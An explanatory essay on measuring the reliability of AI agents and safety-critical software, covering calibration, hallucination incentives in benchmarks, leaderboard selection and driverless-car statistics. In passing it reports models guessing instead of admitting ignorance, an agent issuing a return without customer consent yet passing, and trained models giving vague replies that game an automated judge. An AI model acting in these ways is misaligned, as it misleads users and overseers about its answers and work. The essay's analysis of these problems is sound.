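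A tester needs only one run to find a task that an agent always fails. If the agent fails a task one time in twenty, it will usually pass a single check, and the tester needs about 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

### Failures that someone can see coming

Suppose an agent fails on 50 of every 1,000 requests, and all 50 are among the 60 that involve two currencies. The shop can send those 60 to a person, and the agent will make no mistakes on the other 940. If the 50 failures could be anywhere, the shop has to check all 1,000 requests or accept the failures. The error rate is 5% either way. (A known weak spot is also easier for developers to repair, though fraudsters can exploit it if they learn of it first.)

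Risky requests often look the same as safe ones. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that travellers could claim a bereavement discount after their trip, and gave no sign of doubt. A tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages. If the chatbot had been able to report low confidence in such answers, the airline could have passed the question to an employee.

A model's confidence can be useful in two ways. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. To measure calibration, researchers usually group answers by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its success rate. Discrimination is how well confidence separates successes from failures. The usual measure is the probability that a randomly chosen success had higher confidence than a randomly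 chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Two agents can have the same 80% success rate but differ in how well their confidence separates successes from failures. Suppose one reports 80% confidence on every task. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user tell which tasks it failed. The other reports 60% after every success and 50% after every failure. Although this agent is badly calibrated, a user can keep every success and reject every failure by accepting only answers with confidence above 55%.

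The Brier score combines both qualities. It is the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a success, 0 for a failure), averaged over tasks. Subtracting it from 1, so that higher is better, gives 0.84 for the agent that always reports 80% and 0.82 for the one whose confidence picks out every failure. An agent can therefore score higher on a single number even though its confidence gives a user no warning of failures.

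### Twelve measurements of fifteen models

Rabanser and colleagues tried to measure all of this together. They looked at how aviation, nuclear power, car-making and other industries handle dangerous machinery, and drew out four dimensions of reliability, which they measured with twelve metrics:

| Dimension | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome on repeated runs; same kinds of action; same order of actions; similar use of time and money |
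| Robustness | Accuracy when tools break; when data formats change; when someone rewords the request |
| Predictability | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score |
| Safety | Share of tasks without a rule violation; severity of the violations that occur |

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. One benchmark was GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that involve searching the web, running code and reading files. The other was the airline half of τ-bench, cut from 50 tasks to 26 because other researchers had found errors in the rest. Each model attempted every task five times. They then reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made about a fifth of the tool calls fail. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

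Accuracy climbed steadily over the two years, but overall reliability rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. Calibration and safety improved noticeably, but consistency and discrimination improved little. Most models handled broken tools well, but some were less accurate when a request was reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task.

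The gap between accuracy and reliability depends partly on how the researchers built the scores. Accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 80.0% across the agents, and reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. But an agent that fails a task on all five runs counts as perfectly consistent on it, so even a poor agent can score well. The least accurate agent scored 0.80 for consistency of outcome, while an agent with 71% accuracy scored 0.71. A fairer comparison uses each agent's distance from a perfect score. The best agent's distance was 76% smaller than the worst agent's for accuracy and 58% smaller for reliability, so reliability still lags, but by less than the raw ranges suggest.

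Rabanser and colleagues describe the metrics as independent of accuracy, which isn't quite right. For a task with success rate $\hat{p}$ over the five runs, the outcome score is $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$, which is 1 if all the runs agree and 0 for an even split. An agent with 93% accuracy can't average less than 0.74 on this measure, however its failures fall, whereas one with 50% accuracy can score zero. (An early version of the formula gave zero to every task on which the runs disagreed at all. Readers noticed, and the overall trend survived the correction.)

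The overall score is a plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured only by the Brier score. The most accurate agent in Princeton University's table scored 0.81 for predictability, although its discrimination score of 0.54 was tied for the lowest of the fifteen and barely better than guessing. On τ-bench, most models' confidence didn't help identify which answers to trust. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better than chance.

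Rabanser and colleagues deliberately left safety out of the overall average because violations belong to the tail of rare, severe events. An agent that behaved safely 99% of the time and caused a catastrophe the other 1% could still have an excellent average, so they recommend treating safety as a separate requirement that good scores elsewhere can't offset. Separate reporting also showed a difference between two agents with almost the same accuracy, 79% and 80%. One broke a rule in about 6% of tasks and the other in about 1%.

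The safety score has the same weakness on a smaller scale, because it is itself an average:

$$\text{safety} = 1 - \Pr(\text{violation}) \times \text{average severity of a violation}.$$

The severity weights are 0.25 for a low-severity violation, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high, so the worst possible act counts only four times as much as a minor one. The agent that causes a catastrophe 1% of the time would score 0.99. If we treat the order-processing mistakes as violations, rating the one-dollar mistakes low and the 10,000-dollar mistakes high, system A scores 0.9975 and system B scores 0.9987, even though system B's mistakes cost fifty times as much in total. A wider spread of weights would reverse this ranking, but someone would have to justify that choice.

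GPT-4o judged whether an agent had broken a rule and how serious the violation was. A model could examine whole conversations, which matters because an agent can break a rule and still reach the correct final result. Yao and colleagues point out, for example, that an agent could pass a τ-bench task after issuing a return without the customer's consent. But GPT-4o is older than many of the models it judged, and Rabanser and colleagues leave checking its verdicts against human ones to future work.

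The study also used only two benchmarks. Even if the five runs of each of the 26 airline tasks were independent and none contained a severe violation, the 95% upper bound on the rate of severe violations would be about 2.3%. The study ran each benchmark with only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its steps. It also reduced randomness where a model's settings allowed, so the scores may overstate consistency in ordinary use. The finding that reliability improved more slowly than accuracy is therefore better supported for these two kinds of work than for agents in general.

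### CORE-Bench after its scores reached the ceiling

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applies some of the same metrics to a different kind of work, reproducing the results of published scientific papers. The test, CORE-Bench, gives an agent the code and data behind each paper. The corrected version has 39 tasks. The best agent solved all of them, and the next few each solved 97.4%. Researchers often retire a test at that point and write a harder one.

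Agents with equal scores differed in what they got wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with each of two scaffolds, failing seven of the 39 tasks each time, but the two versions disagreed on 12 tasks and had only one failure in common. A laboratory comparing them by accuracy would see a tie, although one version might fail on the kind of paper the laboratory works with. Each version attempted the tasks only once, so some of the disagreement may be luck.

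The researchers also ran five OpenAI models several more times and asked for their confidence after each task. The models succeeded in 93% of runs, but their average reported confidence was only 32.1%. Confidence fell as more commands returned errors, but the number of errors was unrelated to whether the models eventually succeeded. No model's confidence separated successes from failures better than chance, though with so few failures the test could easily have missed a weak ability to do so.

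On τ-bench most agents were overconfident, so a user can't correct their stated confidence by always adjusting it in the same direction. On CORE-Bench the more accurate models were also more consistent, whereas Rabanser and colleagues found a mixed pattern. When accuracy is near 100%, this is partly arithmetic, because an agent that rarely fails has few chances to be inconsistent. But a user with only the agent's stated confidence would have had to check the 93% of runs that succeeded to find the 7% that failed.

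## What does optimising for error rate reward?

Developers train models to lower an average loss, and they usually choose between versions by average error. If a failure barely changes these averages, training does little to correct it and developers have little reason to look for it.

### Common cases and rare ones

Like the overall error rate, the average training loss is a weighted average over different kinds of example:

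$$\hat{L} = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\,\hat{L}_g,$$

where $n_g$ is the number of examples of kind $g$, $n$ is the total and $\hat{L}_g$ is the average loss on that kind. Each training step shifts the parameters to lower this sum, so each kind of case pulls on the model in proportion to its frequency. Cross-entropy gives extra pull to examples that the model gets badly wrong, but only up to a point. With two labels, an email whose correct label has a probability of 0.01 pulls on its own score 99 times as hard as one at 0.99, which doesn't make up for being 100,000 times rarer.

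Suppose one input in a million can cause a particular failure. A training set of 100,000 examples has a 90% chance of containing no such input, in which case the failure has no effect on training. The model may still handle these inputs correctly because they resemble more common ones, but it hasn't been tested on them during training. A validation set of 10,000 examples will almost certainly contain none either, so the failure won't affect which version the developers keep.

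A model can do badly on rare cases even when they are in the training set. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, pasted photographs of birds onto new backgrounds and trained networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds had water behind them, but 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A network could get all 56 wrong and lose only 1.2 points of training accuracy. With strong regularisation, which stops a network from fitting every training example, test accuracy was 95.7% overall but 21.3% on the worst group. With ordinary settings, the network fitted all the training images, but its test accuracy was 97.3% overall and only 60.0% on the worst group. It had probably memorised the rare images while relying on the background for everything else.

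Language models have similar trouble with rare facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves, in a simplified setting, that a model trained only to predict text will invent a share of its answers at least about as large as the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This is because the number of facts that appear once is a good estimate of how many the text leaves out, and a model can't work out a missing birthday from any pattern. Models seldom get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear repeatedly.

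### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Further training could teach a model to say when it doesn't know something, but Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that the usual grading discourages this. An error rate counts "I don't know" as a mistake. If a model's best guess has probability $p$ of being right, guessing scores $p$ points on average and abstaining scores none, so guessing is better whenever $p$ is above zero. A model that knows none of 1,000 people's birthdays can guess a date for each and get about three right. It would then score higher than a model that says "I don't know" every time, even though it would give its users about 997 false answers.

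Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten prominent benchmarks they checked gave no credit for abstaining. These included SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from dozens of fields. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, "I don't know" might get a 3 or 4, while a fair reply containing made-up facts gets a 5 or 6.

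Many human exams deal with guessing by subtracting marks for wrong answers. Let a right answer earn 1 point and "I don't know" earn 0, and let a wrong answer cost $L$ points. The expected score from answering is

$$p - (1-p)L,$$

which is positive only if $p > L/(1+L)$. To make answering worthwhile only above some confidence $t$, we set $L/(1+L) = t$ and solve for the penalty:

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

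For $t = 0.75$, the penalty is $0.75/0.25 = 3$ points (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2). At 80% confidence, the expected score for answering is $0.8 - 0.6 = 0.2$ points, so the model should answer. At 70%, it is $0.7 - 0.9 = -0.2$ points, so the model should abstain. Ordinary accuracy has a penalty of zero, so any guess is worthwhile.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the revised version of the paper, adds an experiment on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The researchers gave four models a simple check against made-up answers, in which the model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges that the two answers disagree.

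| Model | Accuracy without check | Accuracy with check | Score at penalty 1, without check | Score at penalty 1, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who chose by accuracy would drop it. But it also cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% of questions to 14%, calculated from its accuracy and its score at penalty 1, which is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. For most uses, that reduction seems well worth losing 7 points of accuracy.

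The questions in these runs didn't state the penalty. Kalai and colleagues recommend stating it in each question, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and abstain otherwise. When they did, the check improved all four models' scores at every penalty they tried. At penalties of 3 and 9, every model without the check scored below zero, so it would have scored higher by never answering. Kalai and colleagues concede, though, that real users rarely state a penalty. A model that abstains well when the question states the penalty may not do so when it has to estimate the penalty itself.

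This experiment shows which scores favour a cautious system, but it doesn't show that accuracy scores caused the models to guess. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes the related criticism that Kalai and colleagues name two causes of made-up answers, a model's lack of knowledge and its reward for not abstaining, but don't separate them by experiment.

Evidence from training is more direct. In reinforcement learning, a model tries answers and a reward strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, report that a plain right-or-wrong reward often worsens calibration and leads to more wrong answers on other kinds of question. They had the model state its confidence and added a Brier score to the reward, which improved both calibration and accuracy. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that a benchmark's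 grading becomes part of training whenever developers use its questions as a source of reward. For example, only a correct number is rewarded on GSM8K, so a model never gains by declining to answer.

### Objectives that give more weight to bad failures

The simplest change to the training objective is to weight each example's loss by how bad an error on it would be. If hiding a legitimate email is fifty times as bad as letting spam through, the engineer multiplies the loss on every legitimate email by 50. This has the same effect as putting fifty copies of each one in the training set, so a large weight can make up for a low frequency, but not for kinds of email that are missing from the training set. Giving a single example an enormous weight isn't much better, since the model may just memorise it. And if a network already fits every training example almost perfectly, its loss is close to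 zero under any weights.

The engineer can sometimes apply the costs after training instead. If the filter's probabilities are well calibrated, it should hide an email only when the probability of spam is above 50/51, or about 98%. This is the same rule as for guessing, with a penalty of 50.

Costs attach to individual mistakes, but a developer may care more that no group of inputs does terribly. Worst-group training, the method that Sagawa and colleagues tested, replaces the average over all examples with the largest of the group averages:

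$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \hat{L}_g(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. A group's size no longer appears in the formula, so the 56 waterbirds on land can matter as much as thousands of other images. With strong regularisation, worst-group accuracy on the bird images rose from 21.3% to 84.6%, and average accuracy rose slightly too. Stopping the training early, another way to keep a network from fitting every example, gave 86.0%, against 60.0% for ordinary training with ordinary settings. Two other datasets, one of faces and one of sentence pairs, also showed large gains, at a cost of one to three points of average accuracy.

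Without the extra regularisation, worst-group training hardly helped on those two datasets. The networks already fitted nearly every training example, so even the highest average loss of any group was close to zero, leaving little to minimise. The method also needs a group label on every training example, so somebody must have thought of the group beforehand, and it needs examples of each group. To get 56 cases of a one-in-a-million failure, a developer would have to label about 56 million random inputs or create the cases deliberately, as people do in adversarial training.

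Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure used in finance, doesn't need group labels. *Statistical Learning with Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) defines it as the average of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of losses, and recommends it because ordinary learning theory doesn't control the risk of rare disasters. To estimate it from $n$ examples, a developer sorts the losses from largest to smallest, $L_{(1)} \geq L_{(2)} \geq \dots$, and averages the first $k$:

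$$\widehat{\text{CVaR}}_\alpha = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} L_{(j)}, \qquad k = \lceil \alpha n \rceil.$$

Training then lowers this number instead of the overall average. *A Survey of Learning Criteria Going Beyond the Usual Risk* (2021) notes that setting $k = n$ gives the ordinary average and $k = 1$ gives the single worst loss, so a developer can choose any value in between.

CVaR distinguishes the two order-processing systems. Averaged over the worst 0.1% of orders, system A's mistakes cost one dollar per order and system B's cost about 501 dollars, because one in twenty of those orders involves the 10,000-dollar mistake. But CVaR measured on a test set reflects only the losses in that set. If a test of 10,000 orders missed B's expensive mistake, as most such tests would, B's CVaR would be about one dollar, the same as A's.

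CVaR also needs losses that reflect how serious each mistake is. If every mistake counts as 1, a filter with 3% error has an average loss of 0.3 over its worst 10% of emails, and the only way to lower that average is to make fewer mistakes. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) proved in *Boosted CVaR Classification* that, for any classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input, minimising the average 0-or-1 loss also minimises its CVaR. They got around this by training several classifiers and picking one at random for each prediction, which spreads the mistakes over more inputs so that fewer inputs fail every time. This is fairer to the people behind those inputs, but it doesn't reduce the harm a serious mistake causes.

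Wrong labels are a further problem for any method that concentrates on the largest losses. A model that has learned a task well will have a high loss on mislabelled examples, so the 1% of training examples with the highest loss may be largely mislabelled.

### Twenty-seven versions of one model

Public leaderboards lead to selection between companies as well as between versions of a model. The best-documented recent case involves Chatbot Arena, a website where users type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. Companies compete on this score in the same way as they do on error rates, although it comes from votes rather than a fixed test set.

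*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of these contests and found that Chatbot Arena let companies test unreleased models privately and publish only the result they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. Even if all the versions are equally good, the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, like the clean result from the developer with twenty versions and 1,000 trials. To demonstrate this, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

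LMArena, which runs the site, disputes much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It says that its testing rules had been public since March 2024, that any company could use them, and that the two identical copies' scores had overlapping margins of error. The margins did overlap, but picking the best of many scores is a problem because the scores are noisy. If a company tested 27 identical copies, each with a margin of 21 points, the highest score would overstate the model by about 21 points on average.

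The noise shrinks as votes accumulate. LMArena estimates the boost at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues' simulations gave much larger figures, about 100 points for 10 versions in one case and 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena objects that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions vary. The smaller estimate looks more believable as a measure of luck alone.

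When versions really differ, choosing the winner also selects for whatever Chatbot Arena's voters like. LMArena regards this as a benefit, because it helps companies find their best model. Singh and colleagues worry that the gains don't carry over to other uses. When they raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as judge instead of human voters. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since LMArena runs Chatbot Arena and several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models.

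Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the site's policy as of April 2026, still allows private testing of several versions. Arena marks a model's score as preliminary until the model has received enough votes after release. These new votes remove the luck that comes from picking the highest-scoring version, much as a new test set would, but they come from the same kind of voters.

### Richer scores can be gamed too

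Developers still have good reasons to measure accuracy. Singh and colleagues themselves credit leaderboards with driving progress in computer science, and a right-or-wrong score lets people compare models without agreeing on how bad each mistake is. Kalai and colleagues note that an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for a lift, so no single penalty suits every use. Guessing can also be useful. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests models, gives the example of programming, where an attempt that might not work is often worth making.

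*AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes a test of factual questions, built by Artificial Analysis, that subtracts points for wrong answers but not for abstaining. At its launch, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. By late 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Claude Fable 5.2 as the most accurate model, at 79%, but Gemini 4 Carbon had one of the two lowest hallucination rates, at 4%, so a buyer has to decide which measure matters more. A model can easily lower its hallucination rate by answering very few questions. In an earlier 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

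Rewarding abstention in training can cause the same problem. *CalibraRL* (2026) found that models sometimes abstained on questions they could often answer correctly, so it made the reward for abstaining depend on how well the model did on each question when it didn't abstain.

*KARL* (2026) set out to reward right answers, penalise wrong ones and treat "I don't know" separately. At first, a language model judged which of the three categories each reply belonged to, and training produced vague replies. The judge could count a vague reply as correct if it included the right answer and as uncertain if it didn't, so the model could avoid the penalty either way. *KARL* fixed this by searching each reply for phrases such as "I don't know" and sending only the remaining replies to the judge.

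## How does an error rate per example become a failure rate in use?

Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of a serious failure per use. Someone who uses it ten times a day will probably never see the failure, but a service that handles a million requests a day will average about one failure a day. Converting a per-example error rate into a failure rate in use requires a figure for how often the model is used and an assumption about whether failures are independent.

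### From one use to a million

If each of $n$ independent uses fails with probability $p$, they all go well with probability $(1-p)^n$, as in a clean test. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n \approx 1-e^{-np}.$$

The approximation holds when $p$ is small. The product $np$ is the expected number of failures, and when it is well below 1, it is also roughly the chance of at least one failure.

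| Number of uses | Chance of a failure at 1 in 1,000 | Chance of a failure at 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 100% | 63% |

By the rule of three, a system that has passed 1,000 independent trials without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as 0.3%, or about 3,000 failures in its first million uses. To lower that bound to one expected failure per million uses, the developer would need about three million trials without a failure.

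Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, describes the same difficulty in terms of time. After a system has run for $t_0$ hours without failing, one can claim only a 50:50 chance that it will run for another $t_0$ hours. The argument is Bayesian and starts from someone who considers every failure rate equally plausible. For that person, the chance of surviving a further $t$ hours is

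$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t},$$

which is one half when $t = t_0$ and 1 in 11 when $t$ is ten times as long. Counting uses instead of hours, 1,000 clean trials give a chance of only about 1 in 1,000 that the next million uses will all go well. Someone with good reasons to trust the system beforehand can claim better odds, but the extra confidence comes from those reasons and not from the test.

### Inputs, demands, hours and missions

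Engineers state failure rates in several units. A rate per input divides failures by the number of times a program computes an output. A rate per demand suits equipment that is mostly idle, such as an emergency shutdown system for a reactor. A rate per hour suits something that runs all the time, and a rate per mission covers a whole flight or shift. Some targets limit downtime instead. One planned American air traffic control system was supposed to be down for no more than three seconds a year.

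To convert a rate per input into a rate per mission, one needs the number of inputs per hour, $K$, and the length of the mission in hours, $t$. The mission then contains $n = Kt$ inputs, and

$$P_{\text{mission}} \approx 1-e^{-Ktp}.$$

A car that processes ten camera images a second and misreads one image in a million will misread one about every 28 hours of driving. This calculation treats the images as independent, but consecutive images look almost the same. The car might go for weeks without a mistake and then misread the same lorry in thirty images in a row, which is more dangerous than thirty isolated mistakes.

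*Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) sets out when this kind of calculation is justified. Besides representative inputs and grading that catches every failure, the calculation requires a constant chance of failure and software whose response depends only on the current input. A reactor protection program that resets itself after each demand can meet this last condition, but an operating system generally can't, because its memory keeps traces of what it has done since it started. Similarly, a chatbot that begins each conversation afresh comes closer to meeting the condition than an assistant that keeps notes from one week to the next.

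### A billion ten-hour missions

The best-known calculation of this kind comes from two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They took a requirement typical of aircraft control, a chance of failure of at most one in a billion over a ten-hour mission, and a program that handles ten inputs a second. One mission contains 360,000 inputs, so the failure rate per input has to be at most

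$$p = \frac{-\ln(1-10^{-9})}{360{,}000} \approx 2.8 \times 10^{-15}.$$

A program that only just met this requirement would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before its first failure. Testing one unit until it failed would take over a million years. Testing ten units at once would take 114,000 years, and testing 10,000 would take 114 years. The testers would then have seen only one failure, which is very weak evidence about the rate.

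Developers normally fix the bugs they find in testing, so failures become rarer. Butler and Finelli tried to predict the final failure rate from this trend, using data on a program whose failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years, so nobody could check that the trend held that far.

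Debugging also gives diminishing returns, because testers tend to find the most common bugs first. In one command and control system that Littlewood examined, the estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 seconds after 40 failures to 1,054 seconds after 130. Total testing time rose from 6,380 to 74,364 seconds, so almost twelve times as much testing produced less than a fourfold improvement. In records from large IBM systems, about a third of the bugs were so rare that each would appear only about once in 5,000 years of running.

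A repair can also introduce a new bug. For safety-critical software, Littlewood's cautious approach is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the failure-free use since the last repair. The same caution applies at least as strongly to a machine-learning system, because retraining a model may change its behaviour on inputs unrelated to the fault its developers wanted to fix.

### Slow systems, and whether a chatbot is one

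Butler and Finelli allow one exception. If a system receives inputs rarely in use but testers can run them quickly, the expected time to the first failure in testing is

$$D \approx \frac{R \times Kt}{P_{\text{mission}}},$$

where $R$ is the time needed to test one input. Suppose a test takes a tenth of a second and the target is still one failure in a billion ten-hour missions.

| Inputs in real use | Expected testing time |
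|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 32 years |
| 1 per day | 1.3 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

They didn't expect this to help much with aircraft, where nobody can slow the inputs down. Slow systems also tend to take longer over each input, and testers must check each answer, which often takes longer than producing it.

A chatbot seems at first to be easy to test for rare failures, because its developer can run thousands of copies at once, while one person might send it only ten requests a day. If the developer ran three million conversations without a failure, it could conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million. A person making 3,650 requests a year would then have at most about a 0.4% chance of encountering a failure that year.

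But the developer is responsible for all the users. If 100 million people each send ten requests a day, a failure rate of one in a million allows 1,000 failures a day. Showing that the service fails less than once a year would take more than a trillion requests without a failure. Nobody would ask for that much evidence if the failure were a rude answer, but even one failure a year is too many if it means helping somebody kill a large number of people.

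The other obstacle is judging the answers. If a person needed two minutes to check each conversation, checking three million would take 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work. An automatic grader is much faster but may miss failures. Fast testing therefore helps chatbot developers with moderately rare failures, perhaps one in 100,000 conversations, if the test conversations resemble real ones. It isn't enough to confirm that the worst failures are as rare as a very large service needs them to be.

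### Targets in aviation and nuclear power

For flight control in civil aircraft, the usual target is at most $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per flight hour. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs), with separate limits for functions that act on demand and functions that run continuously. Ladkin gives the limits together with the amount of failure-free use needed to support each at 95% confidence:

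| Level | Limit per demand | Clean demands needed | Limit per hour | Clean hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | $10^{-1}$ | 30 | $10^{-5}$ | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 | $10^{-2}$ | 300 | $10^{-6}$ | 3 million |
| SIL 3 | $10^{-3}$ | 3,000 | $10^{-7}$ | 30 million |
| SIL 4 | $10^{-4}$ | 30,000 | $10^{-8}$ | 300 million |

Comparing the two kinds of limit requires knowing how often demands come. At Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, the software that shuts down the reactor had a target of $10^{-3}$ failures per demand, a number a million times higher than the aviation target. If the reactor needed an emergency shutdown once a year, software that just met this target would fail to provide it about once in 1,000 years. The station also has a simpler hard-wired system as a backup. A program with the same failure rate per input that received ten inputs a second would fail about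 every 100 seconds.

The original target for Sizewell B's software was $10^{-4}$ failures per demand. According to Littlewood, the experts agreed that the evidence didn't support this figure but did support $10^{-3}$, which they found was enough after re-examining the safety of the whole plant. Showing $10^{-4}$ at 99% confidence takes about 46,000 demands without a failure. Engineers ran a statistical test of that size on the software only after the station had its licence.

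The IEC limits apply to a whole safety function, including its hardware. The standard sets no such limits for software alone, because it classes software failures as systematic, meaning that the same input in the same circumstances always produces the same failure. Littlewood thinks this distinction is misleading. Even if a bug always causes a failure on a certain input, nobody knows when that input will next arrive, so the time of the next failure is uncertain and should still be described by a probability. The same reasoning applies to a neural network that always misreads a particular road sign.

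### How many miles would show that a driverless car is safe?

Driving is a useful case because human drivers provide a benchmark and because driverless cars have now covered enormous distances. Before they had, Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, worked out for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, how far they would need to go. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet's rate was no higher, it would have to drive

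$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-1.09\times10^{-8})} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years.

A real fleet will eventually have fatal crashes, and then it needs many more miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. To show that the fleet is better than human drivers, the distance depends on the gap between the human rate $\lambda_H$ and the fleet's rate $\lambda_A$:

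$$n = \lambda_A\left(\frac{1.645+0.842}{\lambda_H-\lambda_A}\right)^2.$$

The two numbers on top correspond to 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. If the fleet's death rate is 20% lower than the human one, showing the improvement takes about 11 billion miles, which the hundred cars would need 500 years to drive. Showing a 5% improvement takes 215 billion miles. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so showing a 20% improvement in reported injuries takes about 161 million miles.

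These figures are optimistic because they are calculated as if the human rate were known exactly. Many crashes go unreported, and the rate changes over time. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because of better vehicles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone couldn't establish safety before release.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. That is almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation. The company compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Each comparison counts every crash of a given severity, whoever was at fault.

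| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's percentages and the number of crashes it says its cars avoided. The intervals use the exact Poisson method, which Waymo also uses for its crash rates, and treat the human rates as known. The interval for serious crashes is wide because there were only three. Waymo relies on police reports to classify these crashes and marks a case as unknown if it can't get the report in time. Two more serious crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 91%.

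Results for single cities need more care. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta because it had none in those cities. Human drivers would have had about ten in Los Angeles, so luck is very unlikely to explain the result there. In June, Waymo reported that human drivers would have had about 1.2 in Atlanta over the 5.4 million miles its cars had driven there. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a 30% chance of no serious crashes over that distance.

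The improvement also varies by type of crash. Human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15, a reduction of 96%. For front-to-rear crashes the figures are 169 and 88, a reduction of 48%. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered the first 56.7 million miles, also found a 96% reduction at intersections, with an interval from 87% to 99%.

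None of this settles how Waymo compares on deaths. At the 2013 national rate, we would expect about three deaths in 271 million miles, and a fleet with that rate would have no deaths about 5% of the time. Even a record with no deaths would only just show that the fleet was no worse than the national average, which includes motorways and country roads that Waymo's recorded miles don't cover. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistical test of deaths, so it counts them together with serious injuries. A large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, since the two often have the same causes. But a driverless car's few crashes might be unusually deadly, and with only about three deaths expected, the data can't rule that out.

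There are several reasons to be careful with the human comparison:

- The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and old cars. A sober driver in a new car is a harder standard. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an insurance study that went part of the way, over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.
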